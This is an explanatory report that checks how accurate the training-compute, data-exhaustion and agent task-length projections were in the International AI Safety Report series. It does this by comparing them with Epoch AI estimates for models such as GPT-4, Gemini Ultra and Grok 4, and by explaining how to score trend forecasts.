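# How accurate were the AI trend projections cited in government documents?

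## Which projections did governments cite, and where did they come from?

An AI trend projection is a dated or numerical forecast about AI, made by measuring how fast a quantity has grown and extending the trend. Between 2022 and 2025, such projections moved from research papers into documents that ministers and regulators read. In a typical example, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) projected that, if recent trends continued, developers would train models with roughly 100 times the computing power of the largest 2023 models by the end of 2026, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the group of 96 experts who produced the report, and thirty governments nominated people to its advisory panel.

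Growth of 100-fold in about three years would matter for electricity grids, chip supply, and any law whose duties depend on how much computing went into a model. The projection's target date has almost arrived, so we can check it, but this takes some care because several sources relayed the figure before it reached a minister.

### What the projections measure

A language model learns by processing text and adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, so that it predicts the text better. Each adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of these arithmetic steps over the whole training run. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one such step. (It is a total, like kilometres travelled, and not a speed.) For ordinary language models there is a handy approximation:

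training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP, or roughly 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) steps.

Real models had reached that size by 2023. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim version of the same project, named Inflection-2 as the largest model with a publicly reported compute budget, at 10^25 FLOP. Notable models of 2010 had used about 10^15 FLOP. A hundredfold increase from Inflection-2 means 10^27 FLOP. But that starting point is uncertain, because OpenAI never disclosed the figure for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and outside estimates for such undisclosed models are accurate only to within a factor of five.

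Researchers express growth either as a yearly multiple or as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. If compute grows by a factor g each year, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g, which is six months at 4x a year and a little over five at 5x. Small differences in the yearly rate compound. Over seven years, compute grows about 16,000-fold at 4x a year and about 78,000-fold at 5x. At 4x a year, compute grows 100-fold in 3.3 years and 10,000-fold in 6.6 years. Starting from autumn 2023, it would reach those levels around the end of 2026 and spring 2030, respectively.

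A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law or rule places duties on a model's developer. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in the main US rules. Rule-makers favor compute because a developer can calculate it before the model exists, when nobody can yet test what the model does. A fixed threshold is a problem, though, because the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing. At 4x a year, it rises from the EU threshold to the US one in 20 months.

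Text is the other big input to training. In the January 2025 report, Bengio put the growth of training datasets at 2.5x a year. A leading model of 2017 trained on a few billion words, and the leading models of 2023 trained on several trillion. People write new text far more slowly than that, so if the trend holds, a training run will eventually need as much text as the whole usable stock of public human-written text. This point is called data exhaustion.

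The last quantity, the time horizon, measures what AI agents can do. Agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. Fox's explainer for policymakers, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes the calculation. Researchers first time human experts on tasks that range from a few seconds to several hours or more, then estimate how an AI model's chance of success depends on that human time. The agent usually finishes much faster than the human, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

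The length of task that AI systems are reported to handle depends heavily on the success rate used. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, put the best systems at just over two hours for 50% success and about 25 minutes for 80%. The October 2025 update on capabilities (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gave only the 50% figure. An official who compared the "over 2 hours" in the October update with the "about half an hour" in the opening pages of the February edition could easily conclude that AI agents had got worse.

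### The documents and who stands behind them

Most of the projections come from a single series of reports. In November 2023 the UK hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the countries present, along with the EU and the UN, agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. An interim version by 75 experts came out in May 2024, in time for the next summit in Seoul, and the full report followed in January 2025. Work on the text ended on 5 December 2024, and within weeks Bengio had to add a note about test results from o3, a new OpenAI model.

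The experts concluded that one publication a year was too slow, so they added shorter Key Updates. In the October 2025 update, on capabilities, Bengio and colleagues reported time horizons as measurements and gave no dated projections of time horizons or compute. The November update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), covered risk management. The second full edition appeared in February 2026, and its trend data run to 2025.

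The UK government started the project, supplied most of the secretariat and published the volumes in a departmental research series. Over 30 countries and international organisations back the project, including the EU, the OECD and the UN, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). But the independent experts had full discretion over the content, and each volume carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of those governments. The Australian government's page on the October update, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025), describes the aim as providing scientific information for policymaking, without specific policy recommendations.

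Experts whom governments had asked for evidence projected the hundredfold increase, and governments circulated it, so the prediction was not the thirty governments' own. But the advisory panel for the January 2025 report included government officials such as Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce and Chris Johnson, chief scientific adviser at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

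The UK government also published its own papers around the time of the Bletchley summit, from the same department and from the Government Office for Science. Officials were responsible for these papers, so they were closer to the government than the Report is, but they were discussion papers and did not commit ministers to anything.

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the EU AI Act in 2024. Under this law, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission and normally meet extra duties to assess and reduce risks. In the US, an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California legislators used the same number in a state law later that year. These thresholds are fixed numbers, not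 projections, so anyone estimating how many models will cross them needs a growth rate from another source.

### From measurer to official text

For compute, the source is nearly always Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of notable AI models with an estimate of the FLOP used to train each. The hundredfold figure passed through only a few sources, which are easy to trace from the reference list of the January 2025 report.

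In 2022 six researchers fitted growth lines to estimates of training compute. The report cites that work for its claim that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. In 2024 one of the six, Jaime Sevilla, published an Epoch AI article that estimated compute growth for frontier models at 4 to 5x a year. Bengio cites this article to support the projection of 100 times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2026 and 10,000 times by the end of the decade.

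To address whether physical limits would get in the way, the document cited another Epoch AI study, by Sevilla and others, which examined four constraints: power, chips, data, and the time it takes to move information around inside a very large training run. The study concluded that runs 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's looked technically feasible by 2030, or 100,000 times if chip production were the only constraint. The past trend, the extrapolation and the feasibility estimate therefore all came from Epoch AI.

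The number changed slightly at each step:

- Sevilla gave a range of 4 to 5x a year, and the January 2025 report has approximately 4x. The second edition has about 5x.
- In the interim report Bengio projected 40x to 100x by the end of 2026. Eight months later the range had become a single figure, at its old upper end.
- The baseline, the starting model or date from which a multiple is counted, moved about as well. In the body of the January 2025 report it is GPT-4. In the executive summary it is "2023's most compute-intensive models". The interim report has models published in 2023 in one place and models "currently published", as of May 2024, in another.

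None of these changes is scandalous, and all of them kept the condition "if recent trends continue". But the executive summary, which is the part a busy official reads, gives the projection as one round number, with no range and no reference to Epoch AI.

The measurers and the writers also overlapped. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI was in the writing group for the interim report and the full one. Anson Ho, also of Epoch AI, joined for the full report and stayed for the second edition. Both were among the six authors of the 2022 paper on compute. The same six people wrote the 2022 paper on when AI developers would run out of text, which the January 2025 report cites for its projection on data. (The other reference at that point is to Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who studied how far developers can get by training on the same text repeatedly.)

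There is a good case for this arrangement, because very few people estimate training compute professionally, and a report on compute trends would have been worse without them. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, who had some knowledge of their own companies' figures, also had the chance to object to the January 2025 text. But readers may take a growth rate that appears in three successive official volumes as confirmed three times, when all three volumes rely on the same line of measurement. If Epoch AI's estimates for undisclosed models were off, every volume would be off in the same direction.

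The time-horizon projections draw on even fewer sources. They come from a 2025 paper by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The researchers assembled 170 tasks in software engineering and research, from quick bug fixes to features that take days to build, and found that the length of tasks agents could handle had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. Fox calls the METR chart "a key reference" for the Report, and in the second edition it is the only source for the projection of agents' task length.

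For that projection, Bengio and colleagues start from tasks of about 30 minutes at 80% success and assume that task length doubles every seven months. Three doublings give four hours by late 2027, and seven give 64 hours, or eight working days, by early 2030. They state the results more loosely, as "several hours" by 2027 and "several days" by 2030. They also warn that the test tasks lack complications of real software work, such as incomplete information, and that 80% reliability is probably too low for many professional uses.

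Governments have begun to measure AI progress themselves. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents results from tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had run since November 2023. Performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, and models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The eight-month doubling time is close to METR's seven months, which is mildly reassuring, although METR's figure is for time horizons, a different measure. The institute's results describe what models had already done, and officials still relied on Epoch AI and METR for forecasts tied to specific dates.

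### The projections to check

The table below has the main dated trend projections on compute, text and task length in the Report series.

| Document | Date | Wording, in short | Target date | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, interim report | May 2024 | Some models will use 40x to 100x the compute of the most compute-intensive models published in 2023 | End of 2026 | Epoch AI compute data |
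| Bengio, interim report | May 2024 | Some believe shortages of high-quality online text could slow scaling | By 2030 | Epoch AI and Muennighoff papers on data limits |
| Bengio, full report | January 2025 | Roughly 100x the compute of 2023's largest models (elsewhere, of GPT-4) | End of 2026 | Epoch AI (Sevilla, 2024) |
| Bengio, full report | January 2025 | 10,000x, from the same baselines | 2030 | Epoch AI (Sevilla, 2024) |
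| Bengio, full report | January 2025 | Demand is growing fast enough to exhaust human-generated internet text | By 2030 | Epoch AI and Muennighoff papers on data limits |
| Bengio and colleagues, second edition | February 2026 | Compute for the largest models could grow 125-fold without hitting hard limits | By 2030 | None beside the figure |
| Bengio and colleagues, second edition | February 2026 | Roughly 3,000x today's compute if 5x a year continues | 2030 | Epoch AI compute data |
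| Bengio and colleagues, second edition | February 2026 | Agents could complete software tasks of several hours at 80% success | 2027 (elsewhere 2027–2028) | METR (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) |
| Bengio and colleagues, second edition | February 2026 | Agents could complete software tasks of several days at 80% success | 2030 | METR (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) |

As of December 2026, only the two projections for the end of 2026 have reached their date. For the others, we can check only whether developments so far match the projected path.

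The second edition gives two compute figures for 2030, one about 25 times the other. They probably use the same growth rate over different periods, since fivefold annual growth gives a factor of 125 over three years and 3,125 over five. In the January 2025 report, the sentence about exhausting internet text by 2030 appears under a heading that says there is probably enough training data until 2030. Both can be true because the more optimistic estimate also counts images, video and other material.

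The series includes a few other similar projections with dates. Bengio expected training methods to become about 27 times more efficient by the end of 2026, based on a rate of 3x a year for three years, but noted that this rate was uncertain. The report also estimated that the largest training runs in 2030 would need 1 to 5 gigawatts of power. A year later, Bengio and colleagues estimated 4 to 16 gigawatts.

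The second edition also includes forecasts based on judgement rather than trend extrapolation. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave even odds that AI models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions, by 2027 and 75% of them by 2030. The OECD contributed four scenarios for 2030, all of which its analysts considered plausible. In the slowest, AI capabilities stay roughly where they were in 2025, and in the fastest they match or surpass human ability at cognitive work.

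## How can a trend projection be scored fairly?

Each projection in the table has a number and a date, but judging its accuracy also requires a way to measure the error. It is best to choose the measure before looking at the outcomes, because some measure will usually make a projection look good. AI forecasters have little practice at scoring projections. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the field's influential models. They recommended comparing predictions with outcomes, with the kind of scrutiny that climate models and economic projections get. Climate scientists, demographers and energy agencies have already faced most of the difficulties that arise in scoring AI projections.

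### Three measures

The level ratio is the outcome divided by the projection. If a document projected 100 units and the real figure was 50, the ratio is 0.5. Percentage errors are hard to compare because an outcome at a tenth of the projection is a 90% shortfall, while an outcome at ten times the projection is a 900% excess. Taking the base-10 logarithm of the ratio scores these two misses as −1 and +1. A negative score is called a fast error and means the projection was too high, while a positive score is called a slow error and means it was too low.

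The arrival gap is the number of months between the date a document projected for reaching some level and the date it was actually reached. If the level was reached late, the projection was too fast. If the level was projected for December 2025 and nobody had reached it a year later, the gap is at least 12 months.

A projection passes the range check if the outcome fell inside the range that the document stated. The check can't be applied to the hundredfold compute projection in the full report, because that report left out the range given in the interim one. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, called single-number forecasts "of limited value unless they are very accurate". Passing the check once is weak evidence that a forecast was good, because one outcome can't show whether a 90% range is right nine times in ten, and a forecaster can pass easily by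 making the range very wide. A range also reflects only the uncertainties included in it. When Epoch AI projected the number of very large models, its 80% intervals allowed for uncertainty about hardware prices, the length of training runs and how developers spread compute over models. Its other assumptions varied only between separate "conservative" and "aggressive" scenarios, so an outcome that Epoch AI had considered plausible could still fall outside the main interval.

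### A worked example

Imagine a ministry paper, published in January 2024, which projects that the largest training run will grow 5x a year and so reach 125 times its starting size by January 2027. The paper gives a range of 4.5x to 5.5x a year, or 91 to 166 times after three years. In reality, growth turns out to be 4x a year. The error in the yearly multiple is one fifth, and it compounds:

| Years after the projection | Projected growth | Actual growth | Level ratio | Log score | Arrival gap |
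|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5x | 4x | 0.80 | −0.10 | 2 months |
| 2 | 25x | 16x | 0.64 | −0.19 | 4 months |
| 3 | 125x | 64x | 0.51 | −0.29 | 6 months |
| 6 | 15,625x | 4,096x | 0.26 | −0.58 | 12 months |

After t years the level ratio is (4/5)^t, and the arrival gap is t × (ln 5 / ln 4 − 1) years, or about two months per year. By January 2027 the ministry's figure is too high by a factor of two and about six months early. The outcome of 64 is well below the bottom of the range.

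How much this error matters depends on who is using the projection. An engineer who built power lines for 125x has built twice what the training run needs. A legislator who wanted rules in place before the 125x model arrived has an extra half a year. Reporting only the ratio overstates the error for the legislator, and reporting only the months understates it for the engineer.

Some forecasters express the time error as a pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares events with the group's own scenario and estimates that progress on quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The equivalent figure for the ministry paper is ln 4 / ln 5, or 86%.

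The invented numbers are close to real ones. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Compounded over three years, that interval becomes 64x to 216x. Over six years, it becomes about 4,100x to 46,700x, so the ends differ by more than a factor of ten even though the past rate is known fairly precisely.

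A forecaster who knew the rate exactly would still miss. Farmer and Lafond tested trend forecasts on the costs of 53 technologies by pretending to stand at past dates and using only the data available then. They treated each technology's progress as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost moves each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks never wash out. A forecast made τ years ahead then has the error

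(true drift − estimated drift) × τ + the sum of τ yearly shocks

The drift term grows in proportion to time, while the sum of the shocks typically grows with the square root of time if they are independent and of similar size. If a typical yearly shock changes the level by a factor of 1.5, the shocks over three years typically combine to a factor of about two, which is as large as the ministry's whole error. A single miss of that size is therefore not enough to tell whether the forecaster had the growth rate wrong or was unlucky. Several misses in the same direction are better evidence of a wrong growth rate, provided they do not all come from the same source.

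Farmer and Lafond studied unit costs, not training compute, so their error sizes can't be assumed to hold for AI. But they found that long-run trends were consistent enough for their method to give reliable error bars, despite occasional breaks.

### Choices that change the verdict

The level of compute implied by a projected multiple depends on the baseline. The January 2025 report has two baselines, and choosing between baselines can decide whether a projection counts as met. Suppose one baseline model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the other used 5 × 10^25. A hundredfold increase would then mean either 2 × 10^27 or 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A model trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP would meet the projection exactly on the smaller baseline but fall short by a factor of 2.5 on the larger, which is eight months of growth at 4x a year. When a document supports two baselines, a fair score reports both results.

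The outcome is usually an estimate too. If a developer publishes a model's design and the amount of training data, Epoch AI calculates the number of operations from those. Otherwise it works from the hardware, as with the image model ImageGPT, whose developers disclosed about 2,500 days of computing on one type of chip. Multiplying that time by the chip's peak speed, and assuming that training used 30% of the peak, gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large runs typically use 30% to 50% of the peak, so this assumption alone could change the estimate by a factor of 1.7.

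According to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, 90% of "confident" records should be right to within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" ones to within 10, and "speculative" ones to within 31. Its example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4, for which it relied on secondhand reporting. Bengio and colleagues gave much tighter margins for Epoch AI's data, a factor of 2 in general and 5 for undisclosed models. The gap between 5 and 31 is partly due to Epoch AI's grading, which reflects the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more certain than its grade. If the outcome is known to within a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, the measured multiple over GPT-4 is uncertain by a factor of about 7 using Bengio and colleagues' margin, and about 37 using Epoch AI's. A miss like the ministry's, by a factor of 2,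 would be smaller than either uncertainty, and a projection can be called too fast or too slow only when its miss is larger than the uncertainty in the measurement.

Epoch AI tracks more than 3,500 models but describes its list as non-exhaustive. Its staff aim to add major releases within two weeks and pick up others later, during literature reviews. A missing model can only make the true count or maximum higher than the recorded one, or the date a level was first reached earlier. Gaps in the record therefore make progress look slower than it was, and projections look too fast. One well-documented model above a projected level shows that developers reached it, but a long list of smaller models does not prove that they didn't reach it.

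Outcome data also change after publication. Some of the energy projections that the US government scores start visibly apart from the historical series, because statisticians later updated the history. Baselines can change too. If new evidence raises the size estimate for a 2023 model by half, later models' sizes as multiples of it fall by a third, although the later models themselves are no smaller. It is cleanest to take the baseline and the outcome from the same edition of the data, and to note when an older edition would reverse the verdict.

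Scorers also have to decide how to treat vague wording. "Some models will use 40x to 100x" is true if a couple of models do, whatever the rest of the industry does. "Several hours" has no exact limits, but the calculation behind it gives four hours, which a scorer can use. A phrase with no such number behind it should be recorded as too vague to test.

### Can a conditional projection be wrong?

Someone could defend the hundredfold figure by saying that all this is irrelevant, because the sentence begins "If recent trends continue". If growth is 4x a year, the result follows by arithmetic, whatever the AI companies went on to do.

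Demographers have long used this defence. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on population forecasting, Ahlburg and Lutz (1999) describe the argument that a projection is the computed result of stated assumptions, so it is correct by definition unless the demographer makes an arithmetical or similar error. They rejected this argument because users need forecasts and treat projections as forecasts, and demographers know it. More importantly, demographers could compute endless projections but publish only a few, most likely because they think those will come true.

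That reply fits the AI case well. Bengio and colleagues could have worked out what 2x or 8x a year would produce, but they published the result for 4x. They called continued growth "likely feasible" but "not guaranteed", and thought the pace was more likely to become infeasible after the 2020s, and so after the target date. A minister would reasonably take the figure as what the experts expected. The experts also treated it as checkable, judging in the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), that developments had "largely remained consistent" with the earlier trajectories. For compute, their evidence was that companies had announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Those announcements are evidence of intent, but they don't show how much compute any training run used.

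A conditional projection still deserves some credit for its condition, which a scorer can give by checking the condition and the number separately. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton and Lessler, 2025) splits the gap between a conditional projection and the outcome into scenario deviation, the error that arises because the assumed conditions did not hold, and model miscalibration, the error that would have remained if they had. These errors can have opposite signs, so a projection can look accurate because they cancel.

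In an invented example, analysts estimate that the stock of usable training text is 400 trillion tokens, and that the largest training run uses 10 trillion and grows 2.5x a year. They project data exhaustion in four years. Suppose also that the stock is really only 160 trillion tokens and growth is only 2x a year, so exhaustion does come after four years. With 2.5x growth, it would have come after three. The analysts' estimate of the stock therefore made their projection a year too late, and their growth assumption made it a year too early. Howerton and Lessler would add the sizes of these errors for a total of two years, while simply comparing the projected and actual dates would show no error.

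In climate science, *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature published from 1970 onwards. On temperature alone, 10 were consistent with what happened. The researchers then compared the warming with the change in greenhouse gases and other drivers, so that a model was not penalised for wrong guesses about future emissions, and 14 of the 17 were consistent. Several models from the early 1970s had been right partly by luck, because they were rather too sensitive to carbon dioxide but left out the other drivers of warming, and these errors offset each other.

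Separating the condition from the result is less useful for training compute, because the condition (compute keeps growing at the recent rate) is almost the same statement as the result. We can still check whether the past rate was measured correctly, whether the multiple follows from the rate and the dates, and whether the growth continued. A government planning for 2026 wanted to know whether the growth would continue, so a failed condition counts as a fast or slow error like any other, with the reason noted. The separation matters more for data exhaustion, where the growth of datasets and the size of the text stock are separate estimates.

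Official forecasters in other fields have accepted this kind of scoring. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) warns that its projections "are not statements of what will happen", but it still compares them with actual outcomes. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) traces some of the misses to the assumption that current laws will stay the same and tax credits will expire on schedule. Lawmakers kept extending the credits for wind and solar power, and the agency repeatedly underestimated renewable energy. Each edition was correct given its assumptions, but users need to know when an assumption repeatedly fails in the same direction, and they find out only if someone scores both the number and the assumption.

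Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can shape what they predict. No scoring rule removes this complication. Moore's Law began as an observation about chips and became a target that the whole industry planned around. If companies and governments build data centres because they expect 4x growth, a good score partly reflects the projection's influence on what they built.

### When nobody has the outcome data

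All three measures need an outcome, and for the newest AI systems there often is none. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public records and ended up auditing the records instead, because they would not support the forecast. The audit covers 62 selected systems, with evidence up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 27 are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the trained model private, and 35 are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it. Costa checked which had an estimate of training compute and which had a time horizon from METR, and the published totals imply this breakdown:

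| Public data available | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate and METR time horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Compute estimate only | 1 | 35 |
| METR time horizon only | 19 | 0 |

Training compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every selected closed release of 2026. Only seven systems had data on both training compute and the length of task they can handle, so any prediction of task length from compute would rest on seven data points. Whether a compute figure exists depends on the developer, the type of release and the year, and Costa argues that treating the missing values as random would be a mistake.

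The time-horizon record is fuller but comes from very few places. Of 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from a single METR testing programme. They share tasks and methods, so an error in those would affect all 52, and Costa does not count them as 52 independent confirmations. (METR also changed its test version along the way, which complicates comparisons over time.)

The audit is the work of one author, and its 62 systems are a selected sample, so 19 out of 27 is not an estimate for the whole industry. Costa chose systems partly because they had the records that the planned forecast needed, which probably explains why none of the 62 lacks both kinds of data. A random sample of releases might look worse. The compute figures come mostly from Epoch AI, so the audit is largely a check on what Epoch AI could estimate by August. It also covers only public evidence, though the developers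 know their own figures.

Even so, the finding about 2026 matters for the compute projections that fall due this month. Those projections concern the year's largest models, and in Costa's sample the 2026 models without compute figures are the closed ones. Unless a developer publishes a figure or an outside group finds a way to estimate one, the largest known run is only a lower limit on the largest actual run. If that limit is below the projected level, the projection is unconfirmed. Calling it a fast error requires further evidence, such as how many chips the developers had and how long they could have run them.

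## Did training compute grow as fast as official reports projected?

The largest publicly known training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 24 times as much as GPT-4, which is almost exactly what growth of 4x a year would have produced by then. The 2025 report's projection for the end of 2026 requires a run at least four times as large as Grok 4's, and Epoch AI listed none as of September 2026. Outside estimates suggest that the leading models of 2026 used more compute than Grok 4, perhaps nearly 100 times as much as GPT-4. They probably used less than 100 times as much as the largest model of 2023, which, by Epoch AI's figures, used more compute than GPT-4.

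### How 4x a year becomes 100x and 10,000x

In the interim report, Bengio projected that training compute would grow 40x to 100x by the end of 2026, relative to "the most compute-intensive models published in 2023". In the summary of the January 2025 report, Bengio and colleagues projected growth of "roughly 100x" by the same date and 10,000x by 2030, relative to "2023's most compute-intensive models". In the main text, they used GPT-4 as the baseline for both projections and gave the later date as "the end of the decade".

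Both volumes put recent growth at about 4x a year. The total growth this implies by the end of 2026 depends on the starting model. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 5.0 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. At 4x a year, compute grows about 190-fold in the 3.8 years from GPT-4 to the end of 2026, and about 70-fold in the 3.1 years from Gemini Ultra. "Roughly 100x" lies between these figures, so it is a fair round number for 4x growth.

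The calculation also works in reverse. If a document projects a multiple M after t years, the yearly growth it requires is M^(1/t). For the different wordings, this gives:

| Projection | Starting model | Target (FLOP) | Growth required per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, low end: 40x by end of 2026 | Gemini Ultra | 2.0 × 10^27 | 3.3x |
| Interim report, high end: 100x by end of 2026 | Gemini Ultra | 5.0 × 10^27 | 4.5x |
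| January 2025 summary: 100x by end of 2026 | Gemini Ultra | 5.0 × 10^27 | 4.5x |
| January 2025 main text: 100x by end of 2026 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 3.4x |
| January 2025 summary: 10,000x by the start of 2030 | Gemini Ultra | 5.0 × 10^29 | 4.6x |
| January 2025 main text: 10,000x by the end of 2030 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^29 | 3.3x |

The interim range of 3.3x to 4.5x a year fits its source well, since it is a sensible band around 4x. The January 2025 figures are less consistent. Taken literally, the executive summary combines the larger starting model with the earlier 2030 deadline, which requires growth somewhat above the rate given in the same document. The main text uses the smaller starting model and the later deadline, which require growth well below that rate. The two readings differ by a factor of 2.4 in the 2030 target and by up to a year in the date, and a year of growth adds another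 factor of four.

Bengio noted in the interim report that there was too little data to tell whether the long-run trend in training compute had changed during the 2020s. Most of the evidence for growth of 4x a year came from a period when the largest training runs cost far less than they do now.

### Which model was 2023's largest?

The words "2023's most compute-intensive models" sound like a definite reference, but readers can attach at least three numbers to them.

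The lowest baseline is 10^25 FLOP, the published figure for Inflection-2. A 40x to 100x increase from there would be 4 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, a range that xAI's previous model, Grok 3, reached in February 2025. But this baseline makes the projection too easy to meet, because Bengio's chart in the same report included estimates for undisclosed models such as GPT-4, which was clearly larger than Inflection-2.

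The experts probably had GPT-4 in mind. In January 2025 Bengio and colleagues called it "the leading language model of 2023", and the Epoch AI study they relied on to assess feasibility also used GPT-4 as its baseline. But in Epoch AI's data, the most compute-intensive model of 2023 was Gemini Ultra, which used 2.4 times as much training compute as GPT-4.

A comparison elsewhere in the interim report points to a number between the two. Bengio put Word2vec, a Google language model of 2013, at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, and described this as around a billion times smaller than current frontier models. That implies a frontier of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in May 2024. The figure is too rough to serve as a baseline, but it suggests that nobody in the writing group had fixed one. (The interim report's other wording, models "currently published" as of May 2024, makes no difference here. No model with an estimate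 from Epoch AI had overtaken Gemini Ultra by then.)

Even the ranking of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra by training compute is less certain than the estimates suggest. Epoch AI labels both estimates low-precision. For GPT-4, its researchers worked from reports of the chips used and the length of training. For Gemini Ultra, they combined hardware details with a second method, which infers compute from test scores. For each test, they fit a curve relating compute to score for models whose compute is known, then read off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. Their estimate is the median across tests. When they tried this method on models with known compute, hiding the true figure, the average error was a factor of 2.2. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was 4.6 times too high. An error of that size in either figure would be enough to reverse the ranking.

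It is also somewhat unclear what counts towards the target. The January 2025 report gives the 4x rate for pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. But its projection is for "training compute", which would normally include the later stages, when developers train the model further to improve its reasoning and behaviour. These later stages were small in 2023, so the distinction hardly mattered. Developers have since used much more compute for them, which makes a target for total training compute easier to reach than one for pre-training alone.

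### The record up to Grok 4

These are Epoch AI's estimates for the models that matter most to the comparison:

| Model | Released or announced | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Multiple of Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 22 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 7 | 3 |
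| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 24 | 10 |

From GPT-4 to Grok 4, training compute grew 24-fold in 2.3 years, or 3.9x a year. From Gemini Ultra to Grok 4, it grew tenfold in 1.6 years, or 4.3x a year. With either baseline, the compute used in the largest known training run grew about as fast as projected up to mid-2025.

But the largest known training run reached that level in one jump. For 14 months after Gemini Ultra, no model with a compute estimate used more compute, and then Grok 3 used nine times as much. When the January 2025 report came out, the largest known run had grown only 2.4-fold since GPT-4, or about 1.6x a year, so 4x a year would have looked clearly too fast. A few weeks later, including Grok 3 would have raised the growth rate to 4.9x a year and made 4x look too slow. Growth in the largest run is easy to misjudge over a year or two because one company's decision to build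 a much bigger cluster can raise the record ninefold.

All of this growth also comes from one company, xAI. Without it, the largest run in the table after Gemini Ultra would be Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at seven times GPT-4. Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative, and based it on reasoning that Opus 4 was bigger than an earlier Anthropic model and possibly similar in scale to Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. If the estimate is right, growth since GPT-4 without xAI was about 2.4x a year. The projections were about "some" models, so one company is enough to meet them. But Grok 4 was an unusual case, and a government could not judge the industry as a whole from it.

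The Grok 4 estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI based it on about 246 million H100-hours of training. An H100-hour is one hour of computing on an Nvidia H100, the chip that dominated AI training in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI derived that number from what it knew about Grok 3 and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up, and it warns that xAI's public statements are "often vague".

The estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 may be too high. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 246 million hours at full speed would give 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching the estimate would require the chips to run at 56% of their peak, while large runs typically reach 30% to 50%. At those rates Grok 4 would have used 2.7 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, unless xAI did part of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic. Growth since GPT-4 would then be 3.0x to 3.7x a year instead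 of 3.9x. The largest run in mid-2025 was still close to trend, but it is at least as likely to have been slightly below trend as exactly on it.

### How large were the models of 2026?

If growth had stayed at 4x a year after Grok 4, the largest training run at the end of 2026 would use about 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP. That is 185 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 78 times that used for Gemini Ultra, so the hundredfold projection would hold if measured from GPT-4 but not from Gemini Ultra.

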